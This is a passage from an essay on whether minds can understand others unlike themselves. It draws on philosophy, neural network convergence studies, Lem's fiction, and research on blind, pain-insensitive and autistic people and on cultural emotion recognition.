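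Waldberg borrows her solution from the search for extraterrestrial life. Some scientists want to look for general patterns that any living thing might produce, instead of the particular chemicals that life on Earth uses. She proposes looking for similarly general patterns of thinking, beginning with the part of the world that matters to the animal. This would make charity less self-centred, since a dolphin would count as reasonable if it responded well to what a dolphin can hear. But someone has to decide which patterns are general, and so far only humans have done this.

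### Reports of experience

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett extended interpretation to experience with a method he called heterophenomenology, the study of someone else's experience from the outside. Researchers record everything a person says about an experience and interpret it as they would any other speech. They accept it as an account of how things seem to that person, without assuming that it correctly describes what is going on in her head. Then they look for what caused her to say it.

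For example, if a red spot flashes on a screen and a green spot flashes next to it a moment later, many people report seeing one spot that moves across and changes colour partway. Nothing on the screen moved, and nobody could have known the second spot would be green before it appeared. Heterophenomenologists record that the spot seemed to change colour partway across. They then try to explain why it seemed that way, without having to assume that a moving spot existed anywhere, even in the brain.

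Critics such as Joseph Levine say that this approach starts with the wrong data, because we want to explain the experience itself and not what people believe about it. Dennett replies by asking what is left out. If someone has experiences that she doesn't believe she has, she is no better informed about them than the researchers are. If she believes she has experiences that she doesn't have, the researchers only need to explain why she believes it. If she thinks her experience has a quality no words can describe, the researchers can record that belief too.

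This reply defends the method well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the method misses nothing. Suppose a woman correctly believes that a lemon tastes *like this* to her. The researchers can record this belief and explain why she holds it. If Nagel is right about what it takes to know an experience, they may still need a sense of taste to know what she believes. Dennett would deny that there is anything extra to know, so his reply won't persuade someone who thinks there is. The method also has much less evidence to use when the subject is a bat, because bats make no reports.

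### Would extraterrestrials share our concepts?

Interpretation would be much easier if every intelligent mind had to develop some of the same concepts. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that AI research might help settle whether this is so. In *Possible Forms of Intelligence*, McCarthy (1971) explains that AI researchers try to study intelligence as independently as they can of the way humans do things. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, later argued that we could talk to extraterrestrials, provided they wanted to cooperate, because they would think like us despite their separate origin.

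Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, offers two reasons. The first is economy. Every mind has limited time, space and materials, and certain concepts are efficient ways to manage them. For example, a creature that notices 50 features in a scene faces about a quadrillion possible combinations. If it remembered only whole scenes, it would never meet the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. Dividing scenes into objects lets it recognise an old object in a new place. Minsky thinks that intelligent extraterrestrials would also need concepts of causes and goals, and a way of breaking hard problems into easier ones.

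Minsky's second reason, which he calls sparseness, is that some ideas have no near neighbours. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he went through the simplest possible Turing machines, which are abstract computers that follow a small set of rules. Among the first few thousand, most stopped, erased their data or repeated themselves forever. The few that did anything interesting were all, in effect, counting, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. He concluded that a mind developing through simple processes would discover counting long before it found anything similar but different.

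Arithmetic is also hard to alter. If somebody treats 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 has to equal 0 and 4 plus 5 has to equal 3, which makes the system useless for counting. Minsky thought this explains why people can communicate perfectly about numbers even if their minds differ in other ways.

Minsky warned that his arguments were very weak, and the one from Turing machines does depend on a tiny sample. Nobody knows whether evolution searches through possible minds in anything like the order in which he listed his machines. But the conclusion about arithmetic is still plausible, because a creature that builds spaceships has to count. The case for objects and causes is less secure, and Minsky expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. He also allowed that beings far beyond us might care about things we couldn't understand. And he cautioned against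 trusting our own sense of which ideas are simple, since standing on two legs feels easy to us but might astonish some extraterrestrials.

Minsky goes too far when he applies sparseness to private experience. People sometimes wonder whether what they both call green might look blue to one of them. He answers that one of the two meanings would probably be much more complicated than the other, so both people will have built the simpler one. That could be a good reason to think they use the word for the same things. But if two colours changed places in someone's experience, neither arrangement would seem more complicated than the other.

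### Do neural networks converge?

Researchers can now compare artificial minds, or at least artificial systems that classify the world, by looking at their activations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. They mean that if one network treats two things as similar, another will too, even though the numbers inside the networks may differ. This closely resembles Quine's harmony, with training in place of natural selection.

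Huh and colleagues tested the idea on networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text. They gave the picture networks a set of photographs and the language models the captions. For each photograph, they listed the others that a picture network treated as most similar. They did the same with the captions in a language model, then measured how much the lists overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists tended to overlap with those of the picture networks. Huh and colleagues think this happens because photographs and captions are both effects of the same world, and a network has to capture something about that world to do well on either.

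The agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would mean identical lists. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences. They also point out that a picture and a sentence carry different information, so networks trained on them may never match fully.

Later work supports a version of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues studied models that turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's without giving it both models' embeddings of any text. The program had only the overall arrangement of the two sets of embeddings to work from, and nothing like the rabbit that Quine's linguist could see. Its translations were still often close to the embeddings that the second model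 would have produced.

But Fabian Gröger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Larger networks can score as more similar just because they are larger. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores from randomly shuffling which items belonged together. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the networks still placed the same items close together. For example, two networks might both place beagles next to spaniels but place dogs at different distances from lorries. That would still help an interpreter recognise the other mind's word for "beagle", though perhaps not follow its thoughts about how animals compare with machines.

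None of these experiments tests whether minds with separate origins converge. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and text-embedding models learn from similar collections of human writing. A shared origin could therefore explain much of the agreement. A better test would compare networks whose training data had nothing human in it, perhaps recordings from the sensors of two very different robots.

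### Being Caesar and studying Caesar

Some people think that outsiders have an advantage over insiders in understanding a group. The sociologist Robert Merton examined this view and its opposite in *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), when some American scholars were calling for a "black social science". The insider doctrine, as he describes it, is that members of a group have privileged or even exclusive access to certain knowledge, and that outsiders can't get it because of their position in society. He takes the argument about race as the model for similar claims about sex, age, religion and nationality. The outsider doctrine is that people who don't belong to a group can see it more clearly because they are detached from it.

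An insider may know what a joke or a silence means because she grew up with it, and people may tell her things they wouldn't tell a stranger. In support of the outsider, Merton drew on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that strangers could judge a group more objectively because they were freer from its commitments. Simmel also observed that people sometimes confess to a stranger what they would hide from those close to them.

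Merton's main objection to both doctrines is that everyone belongs to many groups at once. A Black woman who works as a surgeon in Chicago is an insider among surgeons and among Black women. If she studies Black farmers in Georgia, she shares their race but not their work, region or, in many cases, sex. Anyone who insists that only insiders can understand has to say which of these memberships counts, because if they all count, she can't understand anyone but herself.

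Max Weber endorsed the saying that one need not be Caesar to understand Caesar. According to the usual account, Caesar crossed the Rubicon with his army partly because his enemies planned to prosecute him once he gave up his command. A historian can understand that without having led an army. Merton agreed, but in a passage collected in *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, he added that sociologists are sometimes tempted to act as though they needn't even study Caesar.

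He concluded that insiders and outsiders have different roles in building knowledge and should exchange what they find. "You have nothing to lose but your claims," he told them. This is sensible advice, and his argument works well against anyone who claims that only one group can understand. But it doesn't establish how much a particular similarity helps with a particular question. We could learn that only from evidence about that question.

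### A world whose operator can read everything

Stanisław Lem's story "Non Serviam" (1971) describes an outsider with almost unlimited access to other minds. The story is a review of an imaginary book by Dobb, a scientist who studies "personoids", minds without bodies that live in a world inside a computer. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Personetics* (2005), the operator says he can enlarge or shrink their world, change the speed of its time, alter how they perceive it, and multiply or destroy them. In a Dutch translation, Lem (1983), their universe has dimensions but no space, and the programmer sets the number of dimensions by choosing its axioms. According to an essay in the literary magazine De Revisor, minds appear in Lem's world only when the programmer builds certain contradictions into them, including some that are fundamental to human beings.

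Suppose that Dobb can also read every state of the computer. Two inhabitants, Ana and Bo, live in a world of ten dimensions. Ana has promised to teach Bo a proof, but when he comes to learn it, she says she has forgotten it. Bo thinks she is lying to keep the proof to herself. Who understands Ana better, Bo or Dobb?

Dobb can predict every future state of the computer by copying the whole world and running the copy faster, provided the program involves no chance and he doesn't interfere. But he still won't know that one of those states is Ana breaking a promise, because nothing in the numbers is labelled "promise". Like Dennett's Martian, he could forecast every state and miss the pattern. Bo's predictions are about what Ana will do, though they will sometimes be wrong.

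To find out what Ana believes and wants, Dobb has to interpret her, much as Quine's linguist interprets the villager. He is at a disadvantage because he can't look at a ten-dimensional object and see what she sees, but he can watch her talk to Bo. Lem's operator says that four to seven personoids are best for the development of speech, so Dobb will have plenty of conversation to study. He can put an object in front of both Ana and Bo and see which words and internal states it produces. Unlike a linguist, he can also go back to an earlier moment, change one thing Ana knows, and see whether she still says the same thing.

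If Dobb succeeds, he may understand her better than Bo does. Bo has only her word that she has forgotten a proof, but once Dobb has learned which states normally go with remembering one, he can check whether they are present. He still has to interpret her, but his access to the computer gives him a very good way to test his interpretation. This might take him a long time, as it does the people who try to explain language models with full access to their activations.

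Dobb also has the advantage in explaining the mechanism, though a smaller one at first than we might expect. He wrote the computer's rules, but knowing them doesn't explain forgetting any more than knowing physics explains a migraine. He has to find the larger patterns by experiment. Bo may discover the laws of his own world, but he might never learn that the machine running it exists, because it is outside that world.

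Knowing what Ana's experience is like is a different matter. If she has experiences, and Bo's are like hers, Bo can know how it feels to be caught breaking a promise in a ten-dimensional world. Dobb can describe the structure of what she perceives, perhaps better than she can. He may also have some idea of her inner conflict, because he copied human contradictions into her, which gives their minds a common cause. But if Nagel is right, Dobb can't fully conceive of how her world looks to her. His power to change her perception doesn't help, because it changes her experience, not his.

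Dobb may not even be able to tell whether Ana has experiences. Block thinks we are in the same position with the android Data. If Bo is conscious, he is better placed than Dobb, because he knows that one mind with Ana's design, his own, has experiences. Bo could tell Dobb this if Dobb ever spoke to him. But Dobb could trace every word back to the program, and he would have to decide whether Bo said it because it was true or only because of how Dobb had built him.

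## Can people understand a faculty or feeling they lack?

Dobb is fictional, but some real people also lack part of ordinary human experience. Some were born blind, some have never felt pain, and others have no arms or can't move their faces. If we can understand a faculty in others only by using our own, these people should be bad at understanding the faculties they lack. They could do well if general beliefs about minds are enough.

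Philosophers disagreed about whether blind people could understand colour long before anyone ran an experiment. Locke thought a blind man might learn to call marigolds yellow and still suppose that the word referred to their texture. Ibn Tufayl, a twelfth-century philosopher in Muslim Spain, imagined a man born blind who learned his way around his city and knew the colours from descriptions. When the man gained his sight, he found everything as he had believed, only clearer and more delightful.

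### How blind people think about seeing

Even young blind children know a good deal about sight. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, mention a blind four-year-old called Kelli, whom Landau and Gleitman described in 1985. She knew that colour is a property of objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Blind adults know how peering differs from gazing. A sceptic could reply that blind people have only learned which words go together, so some researchers have studied brain activity.

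In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned blind and sighted adults while they listened to stories. Some characters formed beliefs from what they saw and others from what they heard. Both groups showed a response in brain regions that usually become more active when people think about other people's thoughts.

A brain region could respond strongly to both kinds of story without distinguishing them. Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, therefore reanalysed the same recordings, using those from nine people blind from birth and thirteen sighted people. A character might notice a friend's worried face in one version of a story and the friend's worried voice in another. Afterwards the listener rated how the character felt, from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). When a character saw something bad,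 the average rating was 1.95 among blind listeners and 1.88 among sighted listeners.

Koster-Hale and colleagues then compared the patterns of brain activity for different sets of stories. In a region towards the back of the right side of the brain, the pattern for one set of seeing stories looked more like the pattern for other seeing stories than like the pattern for hearing stories. On their measure of similarity, stories of the same kind scored 1.1 in both groups, while stories of different kinds scored 0.95 in the sighted group and 0.93 in the blind group. So the blind listeners' brains apparently registered whether a character had seen or heard something.

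This is a modest achievement because the stories always made clear what the character had learned, so participants didn't need to know how hard it is to recognise a face in the dark, and the ratings were about emotions that blind people also have. Both studies used the same scans, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. *Social cognition in the blind brain*, a meta-analysis, found no significant overlap between the regions that early-blind and sighted people use to process information about other people, although this is only weak evidence that there is none.

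Asking blind people what somebody else could see is more informative. Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model of intuitive theories of vision*, put such questions to 20 adults blind from birth, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and 20 younger sighted adults. In each scenario, one person glanced or stared at another from right next to them, from across the street or from the far end of the block. Participants rated how likely the observer was to notice features ranging from a pea-sized mole to a T-shirt.

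All three groups thought that people see more when they are closer, when they look for longer and when the feature is bigger. Wang and colleagues fitted the ratings with a formula that, leaving out the difference between glancing and staring, amounts to

visibility = k × distance^a × size^b

Here k is how visible things are in general, and a and b are how strongly distance and size matter. Because things are harder to see from further away, a is negative. The estimate of a was −0.12 for the blind group, −0.36 for sighted people of the same age and −0.26 for younger sighted people. Distance mattered about a third as much to the blind participants as to their sighted peers. Size also mattered less to them, and they generally expected observers to see more. All the groups gave similar estimates of how long it takes to walk a block, so the blind participants weren't picturing a shorter street.

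Wang and colleagues had predicted this kind of difference because people often say that something is too far away to see but rarely say how much visibility falls with each extra metre. Musz, Silverman and Bedny reached a similar conclusion in *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, a study of 18 blind and 18 sighted people. The blind participants knew that distance and viewing time both matter, but gave more weight to time, while the sighted participants gave more weight to distance.

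These are tests of prediction, but Wang and colleagues compared the blind participants' answers with those of sighted participants, not with what observers can see. The two sighted groups didn't agree exactly about distance either. To find out who was right, experimenters would have to stand someone at the end of a block and ask whether she can see the mole.

Colour is a harder subject for blind people because they can't learn about it by touch or hearing. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 blind and 20 sighted adults. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow. But they agreed with the sighted participants that two bananas are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they made similar inferences about objects they had never heard of. They understood how colour works better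 than they knew particular facts about it, which is almost the reverse of what Locke expected. Blind people also pick up some odd associations with colour. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people, like sighted people, think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. They then correlated each person's answers with the average answers of a reference group of 40 sighted participants. The typical correlation was 0.72 for the sighted participants outside that group and 0.59 for the blind participants. One blind participant reasoned that colours in a fairy-tale book "grab a kid's attention", while a sighted participant just thought of the books at home. Answers from a version of the language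 model GPT-4 trained only on text correlated moderately with those of both groups, at about 0.5. So much of this information is available in writing, though sighted people produced much of that writing.

Knowing about colours helps in predicting what sighted people will do, though it isn't the same as knowing about their minds. Someone who knows that stop signs are all the same colour can guess what a sighted driver looks for. None of these studies tested whether participants knew what it is like to see colour. Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, knew far more about colour than any of them and still didn't know what red looked like, so their success is no objection to Nagel.

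### Judging pain without having felt it

A few people are born unable to feel pain and can burn or cut themselves without noticing. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, asked twelve of them to judge other people's pain. The twelve rated descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, and were about as likely to see pain in a face. But they gave lower and more variable ratings than the comparison group to video clips that showed people getting hurt without any visible or audible reaction. Among the twelve, but not in the comparison group, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy tended to see more pain.

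We would expect mental simulation to help most with the silent clips. If someone grimaces, an observer can infer pain from the behaviour, and everybody has heard that slamming a finger in a door hurts. In a silent clip, the observer sees only the event and has to work out how much it hurts. Most people can consult their own reaction, but someone who has never felt pain has to rely on what others have said. The blind participants who gave little weight to distance may have had a similar problem. They knew the direction of the effect but had no experience of its size.

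Danziger and colleagues (2009) also scanned people with this condition while they looked at others in pain. *Walking a fine line* reports that two brain regions, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, responded in these people as they did in the comparison group. Both regions are also active when people feel pain themselves, and some researchers had taken this as a sign that we understand someone's pain by partly sharing it. That can't be the whole explanation if the same regions respond in people who don't feel pain.

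*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests two other explanations. The patients also used additional regions at the front of the brain, so they may have reasoned their way to a reaction that other people have automatically. Or the two regions may respond to anything important, not just pain. The paper's own experiment supports a role for simulation. When hypnosis dulled ordinary people's pain, their brains also responded less to pictures of other people in pain. But a weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean a worse judgement.

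People born without a limb may also have to reason about some kinds of pain in others. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, when they see another person injured in the limb they lack, only brain regions linked to emotional empathy respond, and some researchers conclude that they infer the pain instead of mapping it onto their own body.

A simulation theorist could reply that people who can't feel pain have still felt fear and nausea, and might combine those feelings to imitate pain. Koster-Hale and colleagues point out that simulation theories allow this. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because testing it would require someone who had never felt anything unpleasant.

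### Recognising movements one can't make

Some simulation theorists think we recognise other people's actions by covertly imitating them. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with no arms or very short ones. With some variation, they did as well as people with typical arms in eight experiments, on tasks such as recognising, anticipating and remembering arm and hand movements.

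People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really is, unless that would put it in a position that is awkward for an arm. The participants without arms made the same error, although psychologists had taken it as a sign that observers were using their own motor systems. These participants had presumably learned how arms move by watching other people. They might have imitated some actions with their feet, such as picking up a cup, but that would have taught them little about which way an elbow bends.

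Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, also tested eleven people with Moebius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth. Some had trouble recognising expressions, but others did as well as the comparison group. The successes are more informative than the failures, because Moebius syndrome often affects eye movements too, so trouble reading faces could have several causes. If even one person recognises expressions normally without ever having been able to make them, then imitating expressions isn't necessary for recognising them.

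The study of arms tested recognition and prediction, and the study of faces tested whether people could identify an emotion. Together they are good evidence against the idea that we need our own muscles, or the parts of the brain that control them, to understand what others are doing. They don't count against Goldman's view that we recognise an emotion by having a version of it, since people with paralysed faces still get frightened.

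### When people lose an emotion

The best evidence for Goldman's view comes from people with brain damage. *Simulationist models of face-based emotion recognition* (Goldman and Sripada, 2005) describes patients who were impaired in both feeling an emotion and recognising it. A woman known as SM, who had damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, felt unusually little fear and had trouble seeing it in faces. A man known as NK, whose brain damage included the insula, felt less disgust than other people and was bad at recognising it.

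Goldman and Sripada argue that if we recognise disgust by feeling a trace of it ourselves, we should expect people who lose the feeling to have trouble recognising it in others. If we relied on a theory, it would be odd for our beliefs about disgusted faces to disappear along with the feeling. A defender of theory-based mindreading can answer that the same part of the brain may both produce disgust and recognise it in others, so an injury there would damage both abilities. That is possible, but it is a rather convenient explanation without independent evidence.

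SM's case is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Adolphs and colleagues (2005) found that she wasn't looking at the eyes in photographs, and wide eyes are one of the main signs of fear. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear about as well as other people did, though her amygdala was still damaged. This finding doesn't explain NK's difficulty with disgust.

This evidence is compatible with the view that people can understand feelings they have never had. NK had presumably spent years recognising disgust the way most people do before an injury damaged that ability. Someone born without a feeling has a lifetime to find another way to recognise it. If most people recognise disgust by simulation, losing the feeling could seriously impair their ability to recognise it, even if other methods can work.

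A single clear success by someone who lacks a faculty is enough to refute the claim that having it is necessary for understanding it in others. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that having the faculty helps. A study could find that blind people understand a great deal about sight, and seeing might still help. The results from Danziger's silent clips and the ratings of visibility both suggest that experience helps, at least in judging amounts.

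### Two blindfolds that look the same

Experiments with infants provide more direct evidence that one's own experience can help. When a blindfolded adult turns her head towards a toy, one-year-olds often look at the toy too, as though she could see it. In *Self-experience as a mechanism for learning about others*, Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) let some infants learn what a blindfold does by blocking their own view with one. According to Wang and colleagues, those infants stopped following the blindfolded adult's gaze. Other infants tried a trick blindfold that they could see through, and Koster-Hale and colleagues report that they did follow a blindfolded adult's gaze.

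The adult looked the same either way, so the infants couldn't have learned the difference by watching her. They had learned it from their own experience and made the simple inference that it applied to her too.

Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, adapted the idea for apes. Some apes learned that they could see through a barrier up close, though it looked solid from further away. Others were given a barrier that was solid. The apes then watched a film in which an object a man wanted was moved while he was behind a similar barrier. Apes whose own barrier had been solid tended to look towards the object's old location, as if they expected him to search there. Apes who had learned that the barrier was see-through did not.

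Neither experiment shows that infants or apes predict others by running their own minds as a model. They may have learned whether a piece of cloth or a barrier blocks the view, and then reasoned from that fact, as theory theory proposes. We could tell an adult the same fact in one sentence, but one-year-olds and apes couldn't follow it, so trying the cloth or barrier themselves helps them much more than it would help an adult.

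### Learning from people who have the faculty

It is hard to draw wider conclusions from these studies, mainly because the participants are outsiders in only one respect. A blind woman whose friend has just seen her boyfriend get into a stranger's car understands trust and jealousy. She also knows that people can make mistakes in bad light, because sighted people have talked to her since childhood about what they can and can't see.

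Koster-Hale and colleagues think this testimony is an important source of blind people's knowledge of sight. They contrast it with how little most sighted people know about blindness. Here a lot of conversation seems to teach more than a little direct experience. Anyone can close their eyes, but sighted people who have done so still don't know how a blind person cooks or finds her way to work, because most of them have never met a blind person who could tell them.

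Studies of children also suggest that conversation matters. Deaf children whose parents don't sign are often late to understand other people's beliefs, although they can see. Many blind children are late too, by a year or two on one estimate that Koster-Hale and colleagues cite, though they catch up in adolescence. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (2025), Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested 116 children aged seven to ten on stories about characters with mistaken beliefs. Totally blind children did worse than sighted children, and the size of the gap depended on verbal ability.

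Not every study finds a delay. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found none when it used suitable verbal tasks, though many of the children were older and might already have caught up. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites research in which only children whose blindness had neurological causes were delayed. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* explains that blind children can't watch other people's faces and movements, so they have less evidence about what others think and feel. Where there is a delay, it may come from this lack of evidence rather than from having no sight of their own to use as a model for other people's.

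People can understand a faculty they lack through the testimony of those who have it. Blind people, for example, didn't have to discover sight for themselves. In H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind" (1904), a sighted man stumbles into a valley where everyone has been blind for generations. He tells them that he can see, but a doctor decides that his eyes are diseased and affecting his brain. The villagers can question him and watch what he does, but he is the only sighted person there and they think he is mad.

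## Do people of the same kind read each other better?

The villagers in Wells's story lack a sense, but people with the same senses and emotions misunderstand each other too. If likeness helps, people who share a culture, a way of thinking or a major experience should read each other better than people who don't. Psychologists have tested all three kinds of likeness. Some of their experiments measured accuracy, while others measured how well people got on, how confident they were, or whether they felt understood. These other measures don't establish accuracy, since two old friends may enjoy a long talk and still misjudge what is worrying each other.

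### Faces from home and abroad

*On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) combined the results of many studies in which people had to identify the emotion someone was expressing. People identified emotions across cultures more often than they would have by guessing, but they did better when the other person came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. Psychologists call this difference the in-group advantage. It averaged 9 percent, according to *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025).

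The advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact, such as those that lived in the same country or often spoke by telephone. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. Similarity can't explain that difference, because the two groups are equally similar to each other. Practice can explain it, since someone from a small minority sees majority faces every day, at work and on television, while many people in the majority rarely see minority faces.

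Elfenbein and others compare emotional expressions to dialects. People everywhere show fear or pleasure in roughly the same way, but each culture has small habits, and an observer who doesn't know them will miss some of what a face expresses. Laukka and Elfenbein (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, found a similar pattern in 37 studies of voices. The more two cultures differed on a standard set of measures, the larger the advantage listeners had in recognizing emotion in voices from their own culture.

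Another explanation is that people are biased against foreign faces, or make less effort with them. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004), in *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition*, tested this with composite faces made from only the left or only the right half of a photograph. Observers in the United States, India and Japan had a larger in-group advantage with the left composites. A bias against foreigners would presumably apply equally to both composites of the same person, so the advantage seems to depend at least partly on how people move their faces.

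These habits probably come more from upbringing than from descent. In *Cultural in-group advantage*, African American and European American students, along with international students from Africa and Europe, judged the faces and voices of Americans from both groups. The researchers sometimes found an advantage for people who shared a culture, and less often for people who shared a race. If the advantage comes from knowing a local dialect, outsiders can learn it by spending time with people who use it.

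### A stricter test

Most of these studies used posed expressions, which don't always look like spontaneous ones. Cong and colleagues describe three earlier attempts to use spontaneous expressions, which gave conflicting results. One compared how Americans and Japanese people judged athletes' expressions at the end of Olympic medal matches and found no in-group advantage, but only 3 of its 15 "American" faces belonged to Americans. Another found an advantage for spontaneous expressions but not posed ones, and the third found an advantage for both.

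Cong and colleagues filmed Dutch and Chinese people as they recalled emotional events from their lives and then posed the same eight emotions. In the main study, 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese observers watched silent clips from both countries and chose an emotion for each. If only Dutch observers had taken part and had done better with Dutch faces, those faces might just have been easier to read.

Dutch observers read both Dutch and Chinese faces better than Chinese observers did, and both groups found the Chinese faces easier to read. This was true of both posed and spontaneous expressions. The researchers had instead expected each group to be better at reading faces from its own group.

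The result still shows some advantage in judging one's own culture. With posed expressions, the Dutch observers' lead was 5.3 percentage points on Dutch faces but only about 2 points on Chinese faces. Suppose Dutch observers were better at the task by a fixed amount, and everyone also got a fixed bonus for judging their own culture. The bonus would increase the Dutch lead on Dutch faces and reduce it by the same amount on Chinese faces, so it must be half the difference between the two leads, or a little under 2 points. This is much smaller than the earlier average, and in this study it mattered less than which observers were judging and whose faces they saw.

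### The double empathy problem

Culture is only one way people can differ in kind. Autism is a lifelong condition that clinicians diagnose partly by difficulties in social communication, and many psychologists have explained those difficulties as a weakness in working out what other people think and feel. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that although autistic people may struggle to understand non-autistic people, non-autistic people also struggle to understand them. He called this mutual difficulty the double empathy problem.

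Crompton, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Neurotype-Matching, but Not Being Autistic, Influences Self and Observer Ratings*, explain how the two views' predictions differ. If autistic people are simply worse at social interaction, two autistic people together should have the most trouble, and a mixed pair should fall between them and a non-autistic pair. If the trouble comes from a mismatch, the mixed pair should do worst. Researchers in this field use "neurotype" to mean whether someone is autistic, so the people in a mixed pair have different neurotypes.

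Families provide an example of what Milton had in mind. Crompton and colleagues cite research in which people underestimated how well their autistic relatives could see another person's point of view, even though they shared ancestors and often a home.

### Passing on a story

The best-known test of Milton's idea is a version of the children's game of telephone. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight. A researcher read the first person in each chain a story with 30 details about a bear's surreal adventure. That person told it to the second, and so on down the chain. Three chains had only autistic people, three had only non-autistic people, and three alternated between the two, starting with a non-autistic person.

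| Type of chain | Details told by the first person in each chain | Average number of details, all positions | Average share of the first person's details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-autistic | 25, 20, 19 | 12.4 | 59 percent |
| Autistic | 24, 19, 18 | 13.0 | 64 percent |
| Mixed | 23, 15, 15 | 8.9 | 52 percent |

The autistic chains did about as well as the non-autistic ones, and the mixed chains did worse than either. Milton's view predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that autistic people communicate badly with everyone.

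But the researchers' own analysis doesn't support the usual description of the result, that mixed chains lost details faster. The mixed chains started with five or six fewer details and then lost about 1.6 per person, compared with about 2.2 in the non-autistic chains. When the researchers measured the share of the first person's details that survived, the mixed chains still kept less on average, but the rate of loss didn't differ significantly.

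So a lot of the gap was there from the start. The first person in each mixed chain was non-autistic and had heard the story from the researcher, so they can't have lost details by misunderstanding an autistic speaker. Crompton and colleagues suggest that they may have been anxious, or may have simplified the story for an autistic listener. Simplifying it would be a kind of misjudgement. But two of these three people may have had poor memories for stories, and everyone after them could only pass on what they had heard. The study had 72 participants but only three chains of each type, so one or two forgetful people could have made a large difference.

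### The larger replication

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. It was a registered report: the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data, so they couldn't choose an analysis because they liked its result. Each chain had six places and passed on two stories, one fictional and one factual. This time, half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person.

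This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. The researchers compared a statistical model that included the type of chain with one that left it out. Under standard assumptions, the results were more probable if the type of chain made no difference, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual one. Unexpectedly, autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic chains did, though this difference was only just statistically significant.

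Crompton and colleagues think the greater variety of people in the new study may have hidden the effect of neurotype. Two autistic people may differ in age, gender and ethnicity, which can also affect how well they communicate. Merton similarly pointed out that insiders always belong to several groups at once. Crompton and colleagues may be right, but an effect that ordinary variety among people can hide probably doesn't matter much in everyday life. The simpler explanation is that the first study's result was largely due to chance.

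Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, tried a task that depended less on language. The first person in each chain watched a video of someone twisting a puzzle made of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog, and showed the next person how to do it. The 310 participants did about equally well in all three types of chain. This extends the earlier result to a different skill, but it isn't an independent replication, because the participants were apparently the same people who had retold the stories.

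People can do all of these tasks without fully understanding another mind. Retelling a story about a bear takes attention, memory and clear speech, but it doesn't require working out what the speaker feels. The researchers even wrote the original story to contain nothing inherently social. Mixed pairs could therefore exchange information well and still misread each other's moods.

### Judging what someone feels

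Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, tested empathic accuracy more directly. They showed 81 people from the general population videos of autistic and non-autistic narrators talking about emotional events in their lives. While watching, the observers continuously rated how strongly the narrator was feeling the emotion. The researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own, so a score of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly.

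Observers usually named the emotion correctly, and did so about as often for autistic narrators as for non-autistic ones. But they were slightly worse at following how strongly autistic narrators felt happiness and sadness. The average score for happiness was 0.78 with autistic narrators and 0.87 with non-autistic ones, and for sadness it was 0.86 and 0.91. Scores did not differ significantly for anger, fear or a neutral event.

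The study had only two autistic and two non-autistic narrators. One autistic narrator who happened to be hard to read could have produced the whole difference, however many observers watched the videos. The narrators may also have rated their own feelings wrongly. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings, and Cheang and colleagues didn't measure it. If a narrator misjudged how happy she was, an observer who judged it correctly would have received a low score.

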